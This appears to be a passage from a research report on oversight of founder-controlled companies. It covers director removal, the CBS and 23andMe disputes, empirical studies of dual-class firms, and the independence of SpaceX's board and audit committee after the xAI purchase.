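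The usual protections cover a director's place on the board much better than a place on the committee:

| Protection | Effect on removal from the board | Can the board still change the committee? |
|---|---|---|
| Charter forbids written consent | Founder must wait for a shareholder meeting | Yes |
| Staggered board | Removal only for cause; a term may have almost three years left | Yes |
| Another class of shares elects the seat | Founder's votes can't remove the director without cause | Yes, unless the charter or bylaws reserve the committee place |

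"Cause" means something like serious misconduct, and voting against the founder almost certainly wouldn't count. But a founder may be able to abolish the staggered board. In *Roven v. Cotter*, published by Justia, a director challenged a plan to do this and then remove directors without cause, and the judge let the plan proceed. Changing the charter this way requires the board's agreement and a shareholder vote, so it works only if most of the directors already support the founder.

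### Bebchuk and Hamdani's diagnosis

Bebchuk and Hamdani counted 220 Russell 3000 companies in which one shareholder had more than half the votes at the end of 2016. They take it as given that the law relies on independent directors to protect public shareholders when a controller has a conflict of interest, and ask whether those directors have reason to do so.

They start from the premise that a director vetting a conflicted decision should have no strong incentive to favor the controller and some reason to protect everyone else.

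The controller's power over board seats undermines the first of these requirements. Nobody joins the board or stays on it without the controller's support, so a director who values the seat has a reason to keep the controller happy. People also tend to feel grateful to whoever appointed them. Lin (2019), in *Beyond Beholden*, adds that controllers often reward cooperative directors with jobs or board seats at their other companies.

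The second requirement also fails, because public shareholders have no comparable way to reward or threaten directors. They can't elect a director or vote one out, and the controller can keep a director whom most of them want removed.

Bebchuk and Hamdani's last premise is that all this applies even to directors who have no other tie to the controller and have never been threatened. The controller of the fruit company Dole did threaten a director who opposed a transaction he had proposed. But directors know who decides on their reappointment without being told, and a well-advised controller would find some other reason for dropping one.

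Bebchuk and Hamdani conclude that courts should give little weight to approval by directors who serve at the controller's pleasure, and they propose giving public shareholders a say in who fills some board seats.

They support the diagnosis by comparing controllers with chief executives. After Enron, the exchanges took nominations away from chief executives at companies with scattered owners, because even informal influence over who joined the board seemed to weaken oversight. If that influence was a problem, a controller's final say over who joins should be a bigger one, yet the exemption leaves nominations to the controller. This comparison is probably the best part of the argument, though it is weaker when the controller has a large equity stake.

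Bebchuk and Hamdani acknowledge that professional pride and a sense of duty motivate directors too, not just re-election. They also limit their argument to decisions where the controller has a conflict of interest, and want the controller to keep setting strategy. Releasing an AI system early would probably count as strategy, even though the directors judging it would depend on the controller just as much.

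The strength of the incentive also varies between directors. If a seat pays $300,000 a year and a director hopes to keep it for seven more years, $2.1 million is at stake. That would matter a great deal to a professor with savings of $1 million and very little to a retired executive with $200 million.

### Duty, reputation and the cost of a dismissal

Delaware's courts have been more trusting of directors chosen by a controller. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), the state's supreme court held that a controller's role in choosing a director doesn't prove that the director lacks independence. Twenty years later, in a case about Martha Stewart's company, it held that even her control of 94% of the votes didn't create a reasonable doubt about the directors' independence. A shareholder had to show that a director would rather risk their reputation than their relationship with her.

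Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duty of loyalty, but most large companies' charters protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. A director who honestly but too readily accepts a founder's proposal therefore runs little personal risk.

Reputation may be a stronger restraint. Hamermesh, Jacobs and Strine (2021), in *Optimizing The World's Leading Corporate Law*, defend relying on independent directors in transactions other than buyouts of the public shareholders, partly because directors care how investors see them. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025), in *How to Control Controller Conflicts*, reply that investors pay more attention to a buyout than to, say, a consulting contract. Reputation should therefore work best in buyouts, the one case where Delaware refuses to rely on directors alone. This is a good objection to treating buyouts differently from other transactions,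 but it doesn't show that reputation is weak, especially for a director who also wants seats at companies without a controller.

Hamermesh and colleagues also argue that directors can safely resist a controller because a court would block a deal the controller obtained by threatening them. Bebchuk and Kastiel answer that controllers seldom need to make such threats, and that SB 21 has made them harder to prove by limiting shareholders' access to directors' emails and messages.

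An open dismissal can be expensive for the controller too. Removing an audit committee in the middle of a dispute alarms investors, deters possible replacements and gives shareholders evidence for a lawsuit. If it cuts the value of a $50 billion company by 5%, a founder with 12% of the equity loses $300 million, which is more than most side deals are worth. But the risk of such a loss mostly protects directors from sudden removal, because a founder can wait for the next annual meeting and drop the same people with far less attention and disruption.

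Some controllers remove directors openly. At the retailer Sears Hometown, the controller removed the two members of a board committee who he thought were most insistent on a liquidation plan he opposed, according to Justia's *In re Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon argue in *Control and Its Discontents* (2024) that courts should limit the fiduciary duties of controllers acting as shareholders, a role that presumably includes voting directors out. They see the power to remove directors as part of what a controller owns.

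### Why few removals prove little

Open removals seem to be rare, and both sides can claim this as support. Suppose controllers make 100 conflicted proposals at each of two groups of companies:

| | Active directors | Compliant directors |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that directors oppose | 20 | 1 |
| Controller backs down | 19 | 0 |
| Controller removes the directors | 1 | 1 |
| Proposals that go through unchanged | 80 | 99 |

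An outsider who counts removals sees one in each group. The groups differ in the 19 proposals that controllers withdrew or improved, but boards seldom publish such proposals. Even a visible concession is hard to interpret. The committees at Fidelity National Financial negotiated William Foley's share grant down, but a founder who expects to bargain can ask for more at the start.

Conflicts that become public tell us more about what each side can do, although they are hardly typical.

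### CBS and National Amusements

National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, had 79.6% of the votes at the broadcaster CBS in 2018 but only 10.3% of the equity. It had similar control of the media company Viacom. Shari Redstone, who controlled National Amusements, wanted the two companies to merge. On May 13, a special committee of five independent CBS directors decided that a merger would be bad for every CBS shareholder except National Amusements.

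The committee feared that Redstone would replace directors and force the merger through, so it tried to take away her majority. The plan, described in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (2018), was to issue new voting shares to all CBS shareholders, including those whose existing shares had no votes. National Amusements would keep the same economic stake, but its voting power would fall to 17%, reducing the gap between the two from 69 percentage points to about 7. The plan would take effect only if Delaware's courts approved.

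The board planned to vote on May 17. The committee asked the court to stop National Amusements from changing the board or the bylaws before then. About an hour before the hearing on May 16, National Amusements told the court that it had already signed written consents to change the bylaws. Issuing the dividend would now require 90% of the directors to approve it at two meetings at least twenty business days apart. Thirteen of the 14 directors would therefore have to vote for it, and three of the 14 were National Amusements' designees.

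Chancellor Andre Bouchard refused the committee's request on May 17. He thought the committee had an arguable claim that Redstone had breached her duties, particularly because CBS had promised investors for years that it would have an independent board despite being a controlled company. But the court could later undo an improper removal, bylaw or merger, so the threatened harm wasn't irreparable. He also relied on an earlier case that recognized a controller's right to act first to protect its control.

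Other cases suggest that a board may dilute a controller who is about to violate its duties. Bouchard acknowledged the tension but did not resolve it. A board would struggle to use this power if it had to warn the controller first, because the controller could remove the directors before they voted.

The board approved the dividend that evening by 11 votes to 3, two short of what the new bylaw required. The parties settled before any court decided whether the dividend or the bylaw was valid. *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV* (Kotler and McDonald, 2018) analyzed the earlier ruling in October, after the settlement. CBS gave up the dividend, and National Amusements reversed the bylaw changes and kept its votes. National Amusements also agreed not to propose a merger with Viacom for two years unless CBS's unaffiliated directors invited one. Six directors left the board and six others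 joined. The two companies agreed to merge in August 2019.

The CBS directors resisted Redstone and delayed the merger by more than a year, which counts against the simplest version of Bebchuk and Hamdani's argument, that independent directors are too frightened to resist a controller. But the directors could not remove the source of Redstone's power, and many of them had left the board within four months.

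### 23andMe

Anne Wojcicki, the co-founder and chief executive of 23andMe, had 49.75% of the votes, according to Fortune (2024), just short of what the controlled-company exemption requires. In July 2024 she offered to buy the shares she didn't own for 40 cents each. A special committee rejected the offer and asked for a better one. Wojcicki also told the board that she wouldn't accept a bid from anyone else, and with nearly half the votes she could almost certainly block one.

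All seven independent directors resigned on September 17. In their letter, which 23andMe (2024) published the same day, they complained that five months had passed without a fully financed proposal. They said they disagreed with Wojcicki about the company's direction and, because of her "concentrated voting power", would rather leave than have a long fight.

23andMe had a staggered board, so an imminent vote by Wojcicki to remove the seven directors was not why they left. The company's *Notice of Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2024) listed two directors for election that August to terms lasting until 2027, and removing them sooner would normally have required cause. With secure terms, the seven could have kept refusing Wojcicki's offers, but they could not have sold the company to someone else over her opposition. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which no shareholder could vote out, also lost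 most of its members within days of dismissing the chief executive in 2023.

The resignations left 23andMe with Wojcicki as its only director and no one on its audit committee. When a company has no audit committee, the whole board counts as one, so for 41 days the committee was in effect Wojcicki, who could not qualify as independent. The resignations also let her choose the departed directors' successors, because Delaware law normally allows a sole remaining director to fill vacancies.

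On October 28 three independent directors joined 23andMe's board, and the company put all of them on both the audit and compensation committees. Two days later 23andMe announced that it again met Nasdaq's board and committee requirements. Fortune (2025) reported that Wojcicki had handpicked the three directors.

Yet they refused her as well. In March 2025 she offered 41 cents a share plus possible later payments, and 23andMe (2025) announced the new special committee's rejection the next day. The offer was worth far less than the earlier one at a similar price, because the company had merged every 20 shares into one the previous October, making 41 cents equivalent to about 2 cents per old share. Rejecting such a poor offer did not take much courage, but it did show that directors chosen by a founder will not always agree to the founder's terms.

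The company filed for bankruptcy later that month, and Wojcicki resigned as chief executive. A nonprofit she led then bought most of the business for $305 million in a court-supervised sale.

### What a committee can do without secure seats

A committee's refusal to consent is most effective when the controller needs that consent. For example, a founder who wants to buy out the public shareholders without close scrutiny from a Delaware court needs a special committee's approval, and replacing the committee's members just before the vote would invite that scrutiny. Refusal has much less effect when the founder can go ahead anyway, as when a safety committee can only advise.

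A committee can hire its own lawyers and experts, though a safety committee needs the board to fund them. Their written advice can make a founder's proposal harder to defend, and it may stay in the company's records after the committee's members leave. A new committee can dismiss the advisers, but if a court asks, it has to explain why it ignored their advice.

Directors can speak publicly about a disagreement more freely after they leave, because sitting directors generally have to keep board discussions confidential. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive knows of it, SEC rules require the company to report the disagreement within four business days. The company must also file any letter the director has written about it. There may be no such record if the founder quietly declines to renominate a director.

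A director can put pressure on the company by resigning, but only once, and the seat may go to someone the founder prefers. If every member of an audit committee resigns, the company breaks a listing rule and has to find new members. If every member of a safety committee resigned, the company would break no exchange rule, and the board could leave the seats empty or abolish the committee.

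## What studies show about oversight in dual-class and controlled companies

Public fights like those at CBS and 23andMe are too rare and unusual to show how oversight normally works under a controller. So researchers have compared large groups of companies by who sits on their boards, how reliable their accounts are, what they pay insiders and how the stock market values them.

The main difficulty in judging the effects of dual-class shares is that founders who obtain extra votes differ from founders who don't. Adams and Ferreira's review describes a study by Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) of nearly 6,000 US IPOs from 1994 to 2019. Founders were more likely to keep control when private capital was plentiful, presumably because they could threaten to stay private. If the founders of the most promising companies have the most bargaining power, dual-class companies will look good even if the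 extra votes do harm. The bias could also run the other way if founders who plan to enrich themselves are more likely to insist on control.

Studies also differ in which companies they compare. Many compare dual-class companies with single-class ones, and others compare controlled companies with the rest of the market. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the exemption, which requires comparing controlled companies that use it with controlled companies that don't. Only two of the studies below do this.

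These studies all measure results for investors. None examines product safety decisions in which a mistake would harm outsiders, and that harm may not show up in a company's accounts or share price.

### How many companies use the exemption

Few large, established controlled companies lack an independent majority on their boards. The IRRC Institute's *Controlled Companies in the Standard & Poor's 1500* (2012), a study by the proxy adviser ISS, counted 114 controlled companies in an index of 1,500 US companies. Ten had no independent majority, of which seven had mostly non-independent directors and three were evenly split. Of the 108 with data on committees, 14 had no separate nominating committee. On average, 66% of directors at controlled companies were independent, compared with 81% at other companies.

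These counts understate how often eligible companies use the exemption, because the institute treated anyone with 30% of the votes as a controller. At least 38 of its 114 companies had no holder with a majority of the votes, so they could not have used the exemption. If all ten boards without an independent majority were among the other 76, about 13% of eligible companies had dropped that requirement.

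Newly listed companies use the exemption much more. The law firm Davis Polk's *Corporate Governance Practices in U.S. Initial Public Offerings (Controlled Companies)* (2016) covers the 50 largest IPOs of controlled companies between November 2013 and March 2016, and compares them with the 50 largest IPOs of other companies:

| At the time of the IPO | Controlled | Not controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of directors who were independent | 41% | 73% |
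| Audit committee fully independent | 36% | 88% |
| Nominating committee fully independent | 18% | 90% |
| Compensation committee fully independent | 21% | 88% |

The median controlled company's board was 35% independent, so at least half of the 50 started without an independent majority. Eleven of the 38 nominating committees had no independent members. The low figure for audit committees is legal during the one-year phase-in, but it shows that controlled companies use extra time that most other companies don't need.

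Only 12 of the 50 companies had share classes with unequal votes, and 35 had a single class, so most of these controllers were not founders with supervoting shares. The survey is therefore better evidence about parent companies and investment firms than about founders. Some of those owners may sell their shares within a few years, which would end the exemption and help explain why it is less common among established companies.

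Davis Polk also found that 39 of the 50 companies had a rule that shareholders could remove directors only for cause. At 29 of the 39, the rule would take effect only after the controller's votes fell below a set level, when the controller would already have lost much of its power to remove directors.

### The directors these companies attract

*The Cost of Control* (Donelson, Glenn and Yust, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on the exemption. It uses proxy statements from 2004 to 2017 to compare controlled companies that used the exemption with similar companies that did not. Independent directors at the companies that used it were less likely to have financial or industry expertise, had smaller professional networks, and received less pay. The inside directors, who are mostly executives, were better qualified than those at controlled companies that had declined the exemption. Results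 were broadly similar for other measures, including elite education and legal or accounting credentials.

Companies that use the exemption therefore seem to have less expertise among their independent directors and more among insiders, so audit committee members may have to question executives who know more about finance than they do.

Donelson and colleagues also found that companies using the exemption had a lower Tobin's *q*, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of its assets. These companies had a wider information gap with their investors and showed signs of investing too little. The researchers conclude that letting companies opt out harms investors. That may be right, but a controller who dislikes scrutiny might choose the exemption and also run the company badly for other reasons, in which case requiring an independent majority might not raise its value much.

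Born (2016), in *Opting for a Controlled-Firm Majority Independent Directors Exemption to NYSE or NASDAQ*, made the same kind of comparison for 2005 to 2014 and found much less cause for concern. Exempt and non-exempt controlled companies had very similar boards and management structures. The exempt companies spent more on research and development, and there was only weak evidence that the exemption lowered *q*. Since the two studies cover mostly the same years, timing probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The results may differ partly because Donelson and colleagues looked more closely at the people on the boards, whose experience can vary greatly even when board structure is the same.

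Studies of dual-class companies also conflict. Adams and Ferreira compared the boards of 3,290 US companies that went public between 2000 and 2025 and found no meaningful difference between dual-class and single-class companies in board size, formal independence, directors' ages or directors' other board seats. An earlier study they review, Baran and Forst (2015), looked at 189 dual-class companies from 2000 to 2012 and found that those with a larger wedge had less independent and less experienced boards, with more employees and relatives on them.

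Both results can be true. Adams and Ferreira had no data on whether directors were actually independent, so they counted every non-executive director as independent, which would include a founder's brother or a parent company's finance chief. They also compared dual-class companies with single-class ones, while Baran and Forst compared dual-class companies with one another. An average across all dual-class companies can hide weak boards at those with the largest wedges.

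Among companies with a dominant shareholder, those with more independent directors seem to have higher value. Dahya, Dimitrov and McConnell (2008), in *Dominant shareholders, corporate boards, and corporate value*, found this in a sample of 799 such companies in 22 countries. But the dominant shareholder usually chooses those directors, so an independent board may be a sign that the shareholder already intended to treat investors well.

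Field and Lowry (2022) found that mutual funds were less likely to support directors at newly public dual-class companies, especially those where insiders' voting power far exceeded their economic stake. At News Corporation, after its phone-hacking scandal, four directors received less than 70% of the total vote, and less than 40% when the IRRC Institute excluded Rupert Murdoch's shares.

### Accounts and auditors

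Every listed operating company must have an independent audit committee, so researchers can't compare controlled companies that have one with similar companies that don't. Instead, they mostly examine a company's accounts and its choice of auditor, which depend on many people besides the committee. None of the studies here directly tests whether an independent audit committee works less well under a controller.

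Dual-class companies' accounts look surprisingly good. Adams and Ferreira cite Palas and Solomon (2022), who found that these companies report higher-quality earnings, meaning roughly that this year's figures are a better guide to later earnings and cash flow. Palas and colleagues (2023) found that quality rose with the wedge, the gap between insiders' voting power and their economic stake. Dayani (2026) found that dual-class companies also volunteer more earnings forecasts, particularly when the news is bad, and that these forecasts are about as good as other companies'.

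A plausible explanation is that a founder whom shareholders can't dismiss has less reason to make each quarter's results look better than they are. This is a point in favor of founder control and counts against the idea that controlling shareholders generally produce worse accounts. But predictable earnings don't rule out self-dealing. The management fees that Hollinger paid to Conrad Black's private company recurred every year, so they would have done little to make its earnings less predictable.

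Donelson and colleagues found a wider information gap at exempt companies, which contrasts with the results of the earnings studies. They studied controlled companies that had opted out of independence rules, while the earnings studies cover dual-class companies in general, many of which have no majority holder or don't use the exemption.

Evidence on internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep its accounts accurate, is too limited to support either side. The IRRC Institute found material weaknesses, or serious flaws in these controls, at four controlled companies (3.7%) and 26 other companies (1.9%) over two years. At a rate of 1.9%, about two controlled companies would have had a material weakness, and chance alone would produce four or more about 15% of the time. The follow-up report, *Controlled Companies in the Standard & Poor's 1500* (Kamonjoh, 2016), found no material weaknesses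 at controlled companies.

Studies of audit fees disagree. *Disproportionate Insider Control and the Demand for Audit Quality* reports that, in a hand-collected sample of US dual-class companies, those with a larger gap between insiders' voting rights and their economic stake paid higher fees. They were also more likely to hire one of the four biggest accounting firms or an industry specialist, and their auditors were more independent. One interpretation is that insiders with a lot of control pay for a good auditor to reassure investors.

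*Dual–class ownership structure and audit fees* reports the opposite result, that dual-class companies paid lower audit fees than single-class ones, and those with a larger wedge paid even less. The two studies may disagree because they used different samples or adjusted differently for size and risk. The choice of comparison group can't explain the disagreement, because both studies looked at differences among dual-class companies.

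Even if the studies agreed, audit fees would be hard to interpret. A company might pay more because its audit committee demanded extra work, or because the auditor thought the accounts were risky. Low fees could mean clean accounts or an undemanding committee. The finding about the choice of auditor is more informative, since a controlling shareholder who wanted to hide something would have little reason to prefer a specialist.

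### Dealings with insiders

Controlled companies are more likely than others to do business with their own insiders. The IRRC Institute found such related-party transactions at 14.8% of controlled companies and 7.2% of others. They were more than twice as common at controlled companies with several classes of stock as at those with a single class. The transactions averaged about $10 million in both groups.

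By 2016 the average value of related-party transactions at controlled companies had risen to $245.7 million, five times the average at other companies. But Kamonjoh traced most of this to two companies, Century Aluminum and the tobacco company Reynolds American. Without them, the average falls to $4.2 million. Reynolds would not have met the exchanges' definition of a controlled company in 2012, when its largest shareholder held 41.8% of its only class of stock. The frequency of these transactions is therefore better evidence than their average size, though it doesn't show whether the terms were fair. A count includes deals in which a parent supplies its subsidiary at a good price as well as deals that unfairly favor a founder.

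Masulis, Wang and Xie (2009), in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies*, looked for signs that insiders were taking or wasting money. According to Adams and Ferreira, their largest sample had 503 dual-class companies from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s, in which insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the economic rights. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and tested what happened as the ratio rose:

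- Investors placed less value on an extra dollar of the company's cash, presumably because they expected insiders to waste some of it.
- The chief executive's total pay was higher.
- The share price reacted worse when the company announced an acquisition, and the company was less likely to withdraw from deals that investors disliked.
- Large capital investments added less to shareholders' wealth.

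All four effects were larger in companies where insiders had more than half the votes, which makes this some of the most relevant evidence on controlled companies. The results also held when Masulis and colleagues compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones. Because four separate measures point the same way, control is probably related to at least one of them.

The study still doesn't show that extra votes cause the harm. Masulis and colleagues reported associations because they thought nobody had found a credible way to separate the effect of ownership from the reasons companies choose it. The ratio of votes to equity also doesn't distinguish between having more votes and having less equity. If insiders have 60% of the votes and 30% of the equity, the ratio is 2. It rises to 2.5 if either their votes increase to 75% or their equity falls to 24%. Adams and Ferreira point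 out that the smaller equity stake might be causing the harm. If so, making controllers keep more of their shares could help more than limiting their votes.

Simple averages of chief executives' pay are less informative. Kamonjoh found that controlled companies with several classes of stock paid their chief executives over 40% more on average than companies without a controller, a difference of $3.3 million. But their median pay was $1.16 million lower. A few very large packages, mostly at media companies, had raised the average.

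Media companies also allow a fairer comparison, because about half of those in the index had a controller in 2012 and the two groups were almost the same size. In that year's report, the IRRC Institute put average pay at $16.3 million at controlled media companies, 21% more than the $13.4 million at the others. The sample was only 30 companies, but the difference fits the pattern that Masulis and colleagues found.

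A change in Israeli law provides a better test of cause and effect. In 2011 Israel gave public shareholders a veto over related-party transactions, including the pay of controllers and their relatives. Fried, Kamar and Yafeh (2019), in *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Pay Tunneling*, found that the reform curbed this pay and led some of the executives to resign. Because the controllers had not chosen the reform, these findings are less likely to reflect differences between founders who want control and those who don't. They suggest that the earlier safeguards had allowed pay that public shareholders would not have accepted. However, Israeli companies may differ from American ones, and the effects of a veto over pay are little evidence of how well a committee would supervise complicated accounts or technology.

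### Replacing the chief executive

Dismissing a failing chief executive is one of a board's most important jobs, and dual-class boards seem to do it about as often as other boards. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) of 79 venture-backed dual-class companies that went public between 2002 and 2020. The researchers matched each one with two single-class companies of similar size, age and industry.

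Chief executives lasted longer after the IPO at dual-class companies (a median of 5.6 years) than at single-class ones (4.4 years), but only because fewer dual-class companies were taken over. Buyers acquired 16% of the dual-class companies and 32% of the single-class ones. Leaving those deals aside, between 7% and 8% of chief executives left each year in both groups. Poor performance accounted for an estimated 66% of departures at dual-class companies and 59% at single-class ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

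Adams and Ferreira also found, in their own data, no meaningful difference between dual-class and single-class companies in how long chief executives could expect to stay during the decade after an IPO. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), who studied companies that went public in the 1990s, had found that dual-class companies replaced their chief executives slightly less often and were less responsive to poor profits. Dual-class companies have changed since then, from a group with many subsidiaries to one with many founder-led technology companies.

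These findings suggest that dual-class boards sometimes act against management. However, in many dual-class companies the chief executive isn't the controller. Field and Lowry found that chief executives held less than a tenth of the votes in nearly 60% of dual-class IPOs from 1988 to 2017. In about 22%, a corporate parent held the high-vote shares. If a board dismisses a hired manager with the parent's approval, that doesn't show that it could dismiss a founder who holds 60% of the votes.

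Aran and colleagues checked whether chief executives with more votes stayed longer, and found no connection. This test is more relevant, but 79 companies are too few to rule out a sizable effect. A departure also doesn't always mean the board prevailed, because a founder can step down as chief executive voluntarily, keep the votes and choose the successor.

### Returns and profits

Shareholder returns are a weaker test of oversight than they may seem, because investors who bought at a discount for the founder's control can still earn an ordinary return. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), who built the first comprehensive panel of US dual-class companies, found no reliable difference in returns from 1995 to 2002. Adams and Ferreira explain that Gompers et al. took this to mean the market had already priced in the structure. That would not show that the structure did no harm.

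The IRRC Institute calculated average annual returns for periods ending in August 2012:

| Type of company | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 14.8% | 13.0% | 1.2% | 9.8% |
| Controller, several classes of stock | 17.5% | 12.4% | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| Controller, one class of stock | 13.8% | 14.9% | 3.3% | 14.3% |

Over ten years, $100 would have grown to about $254 at the first group's average rate, $206 at the second group's and $379 at the third group's. A large shareholder with a matching economic stake seems to have been good for investors in this period. But in 29 of the 35 companies in the third group, the largest holder had no more than half the votes. The exchanges would have required those companies to keep independent boards, so the group's success doesn't support the exemption.

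The institute didn't adjust these returns for industry, and media companies made up a large part of the second group. A bad decade for newspapers and broadcasters could therefore look like a harmful effect of founder control. The results also changed quickly. Controlled companies as a whole were slightly ahead over one, three and five years in the 2012 report, but behind over every period in Kamonjoh's.

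According to Adams and Ferreira's summary, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found that founding families held the high-vote shares at 89% of dual-class companies in a broad US index from 2001 to 2017. Investors in the low-vote shares of these family companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than investors in single-class companies without a controlling family. Anderson and colleagues see the extra return as compensation for the risk that a family will abuse its control. It could also mean that some families ran their companies better than investors expected.

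Results for profits conflict too. *Are controlled companies underperforming?* (Le and Nie, 2020) compared 176 controlled companies for fiscal 2014, identified by searching proxy statements for the phrase "controlled company", with 175 companies chosen at random. About 51% of the controlled companies matched or beat their industry's median return on assets, compared with 59% of the others. That gap could be due to chance, and the paper's conclusion that controlled companies underperform depends on adjustments for size, debt and other differences. Kamonjoh, who studied larger companies and used the looser 30% definition of control, found that controlled companies had a higher average return on assets.

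### Value over a company's life

Research on market value is the most developed part of this literature, and company age explains many of the conflicting findings. Early studies mostly found that dual-class companies traded at a discount. Gompers and colleagues found that value was generally lower at companies with a larger wedge between insiders' voting rights and cash-flow rights. Smart and colleagues found that dual-class companies from the 1990s traded, from their IPOs onward, at lower prices relative to earnings.

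Gompers and colleagues tried to account for differences between founders by using an instrument, a factor that affects whether a company has dual-class shares but is not otherwise connected with its value. One of their instruments was whether the company was named after a person. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this works, because a company named after a person is more likely to have a founder or family in charge, which may affect its value directly. The only finding that held under all the methods Gompers and colleagues used was that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the equity.

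Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) followed companies over time. They paired 563 dual-class companies that went public between 1980 and 2019 with single-class companies of similar size, profitability and industry. At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies had an average *q* of 3.20, compared with 2.81 for the single-class companies, a premium of about 14%. After adjustments for other differences, the premium lasted through the sixth year and became a discount of about 0.2 from the seventh.

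Only companies with a founder under 49 in a top job had the early premium. That fits Goshen and Hamdani's argument that control lets a founder pursue a vision, but investors may have been so eager to buy shares in certain young founders' companies that those founders could get both a high price and extra votes. Matching companies on size and industry can't remove differences in how promising their founders seemed.

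Kim and Michaely (2019) found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. The young companies traded at a premium of about 9% to single-class companies but lost roughly that much as they matured. Their profit margins, productivity and innovation also declined relative to other companies.

They also looked at how share prices moved when a company announced a change, which avoids comparing different companies at a single point in time. Prices rose by about 3.5% when young companies adopted dual-class shares and fell when mature ones did. When companies merged their shares into a single class, prices rose by 4.4% at mature companies and didn't move at young ones. The companies still chose when to make these changes, so investors may have learned other things from the announcements.

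Moortgat and colleagues (2025) studied two changes imposed on Belgian companies in the 1930s. The Brussels stock exchange began marking dual-class companies with asterisks, and parliament then abolished the structure in 1934. Among companies that had adopted the structure late, share prices fell when the asterisks appeared and rose when it was abolished. Among those that had used it from the beginning, prices barely moved when the asterisks appeared and fell slightly on abolition. This agrees with the American results, though Adams and Ferreira warn that a new law moves many share prices at once, which can make the effects look more certain than they are. The comparison is also inexact because a company that adopted the structure late is not necessarily a mature company.

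The decline in value seems to be due largely to insiders' shrinking equity stake. In Cremers and colleagues' sample, that stake fell from an average of 44% to 34% over the first eight years, and the wedge between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the equity grew from 15 to 23 percentage points. The later discount was concentrated in companies whose wedge had widened. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies merged their share classes within nine years. Mergers of share classes were most likely four to six years after the IPO, and the rate then fell, just as the discount began to appear.

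## SpaceX and Meta: AI developers controlled by a founder

SpaceX bought xAI on February 2, 2026, and listed on Nasdaq on June 12. The purchase left xAI under Elon Musk, who controlled both companies. The listing had a larger effect on oversight, because it gave SpaceX public shareholders and required it to have an independent audit committee.

### Musk's votes and shares

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. The public bought Class A shares, which have one vote each, and Musk holds most of the Class B shares, which have ten. In SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 3, the company gave three figures for Musk's share of the votes:

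- 85.1% before the offering, based on the shares outstanding on May 1
- 84.4% after the offering, if he exercised options on 350 million Class B shares
- 82.4% after the offering, without those options

The third figure best measures the share of the votes he could cast at listing. It became 82.3% when the underwriters bought all the extra shares SpaceX (2026) had offered them.

The share counts in the filing imply that Musk held about 46% of the equity after the offering, or about 40% excluding the 1.3 billion Class B shares that he hasn't yet earned.

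The board granted Musk a billion of the unearned shares in January 2026. They vest in 15 stages as SpaceX's market value rises to $7.5 trillion, but none vest until the company has also established a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million people. In March the board replaced an award that Musk had received from xAI with another 302 million shares, whose vesting depends partly on building enormous data centers in space. Musk can already vote all of these shares, which carry about a fifth of the company's votes.

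### A chief executive the board can't dismiss

SpaceX's board cannot dismiss Musk as chief executive. Under the company's charter, only the holders of a majority of the Class B shares can remove him as a director, chief executive or chairman, and he has 91.6% of those shares. Most boards can dismiss the chief executive, even when the directors expect a controlling shareholder to replace them for doing so.

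Musk can also remove any other director without cause, by written consent. Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five seats on a board of eight or nine. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats, and Musk has most of those votes too.

### How many directors were independent

SpaceX listed with eight directors, five of whom its board had found independent under Nasdaq's rules, according to the prospectus. Before the listing, observers often assumed that the board would lack an independent majority. In May, for example, the heads of three public pension funds wrote that shareholders would have "no independent board majority".

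| Director at listing | Found independent | Elected by | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | No | Class B | None |
| Gwynne Shotwell | No | Class B | None |
| Antonio Gracias | No | Class B | Pay and nominating |
| Donald Harrison | Yes | Class B | None |
| Luke Nosek | Yes | Class B | Pay and nominating |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | Yes | All shares | Pay and nominating (chair) |
| Randy Glein | Yes | All shares | Audit (chair) |
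| Steve Jurvetson | Yes | All shares | Audit |

SpaceX does use the controlled-company exemption for its combined pay and nominating committee, which probably caused some of the confusion. The exemption lets Gracias sit on that committee. SpaceX also kept the option of using the other waivers later, so it could drop the independent majority without breaking a listing rule.

Gracias's investment firm, Valor, leases computing equipment to xAI under three contracts worth $20.2 billion in total. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, which came to $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX didn't explain why it left Gracias off its list of independent directors, but the leases would be a sufficient reason.

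The trial judge in *Tornetta* found that neither Gracias nor Ehrenpreis was independent of Musk when they negotiated his 2018 pay at Tesla. Nasdaq's rules leave that judgment to SpaceX's board, which considers Ehrenpreis independent. He chairs the committee that will make recommendations on Musk's pay.

### The audit committee, member by member

**Randy Glein**, the chair, co-founded the venture capital firm DFJ Growth. He joined the board in February 2026 but had attended its meetings as an observer since 2009. An entity he manages held 277,800 SpaceX shares, worth about $37.5 million at the offer price of $135.

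**Steve Jurvetson** has been a SpaceX director since 2009 and was a Tesla director from 2009 to 2020. He was on leave from Tesla's board when it approved Musk's 2018 grant, so the judge did not rule on his independence.

**Roelof Botha** filled the committee's third seat on June 16, four days after the listing. *Roelof Botha joins SpaceX board* (Gibson, 2026) describes him as a longtime ally of Musk. Musk recruited him to PayPal in 2000, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX扩大董事会* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Botha later led Sequoia Capital, which invested in SpaceX, two of Musk's other companies and Musk's purchase of Twitter. He stepped down as Sequoia's head in 2025 but still advises the firm.

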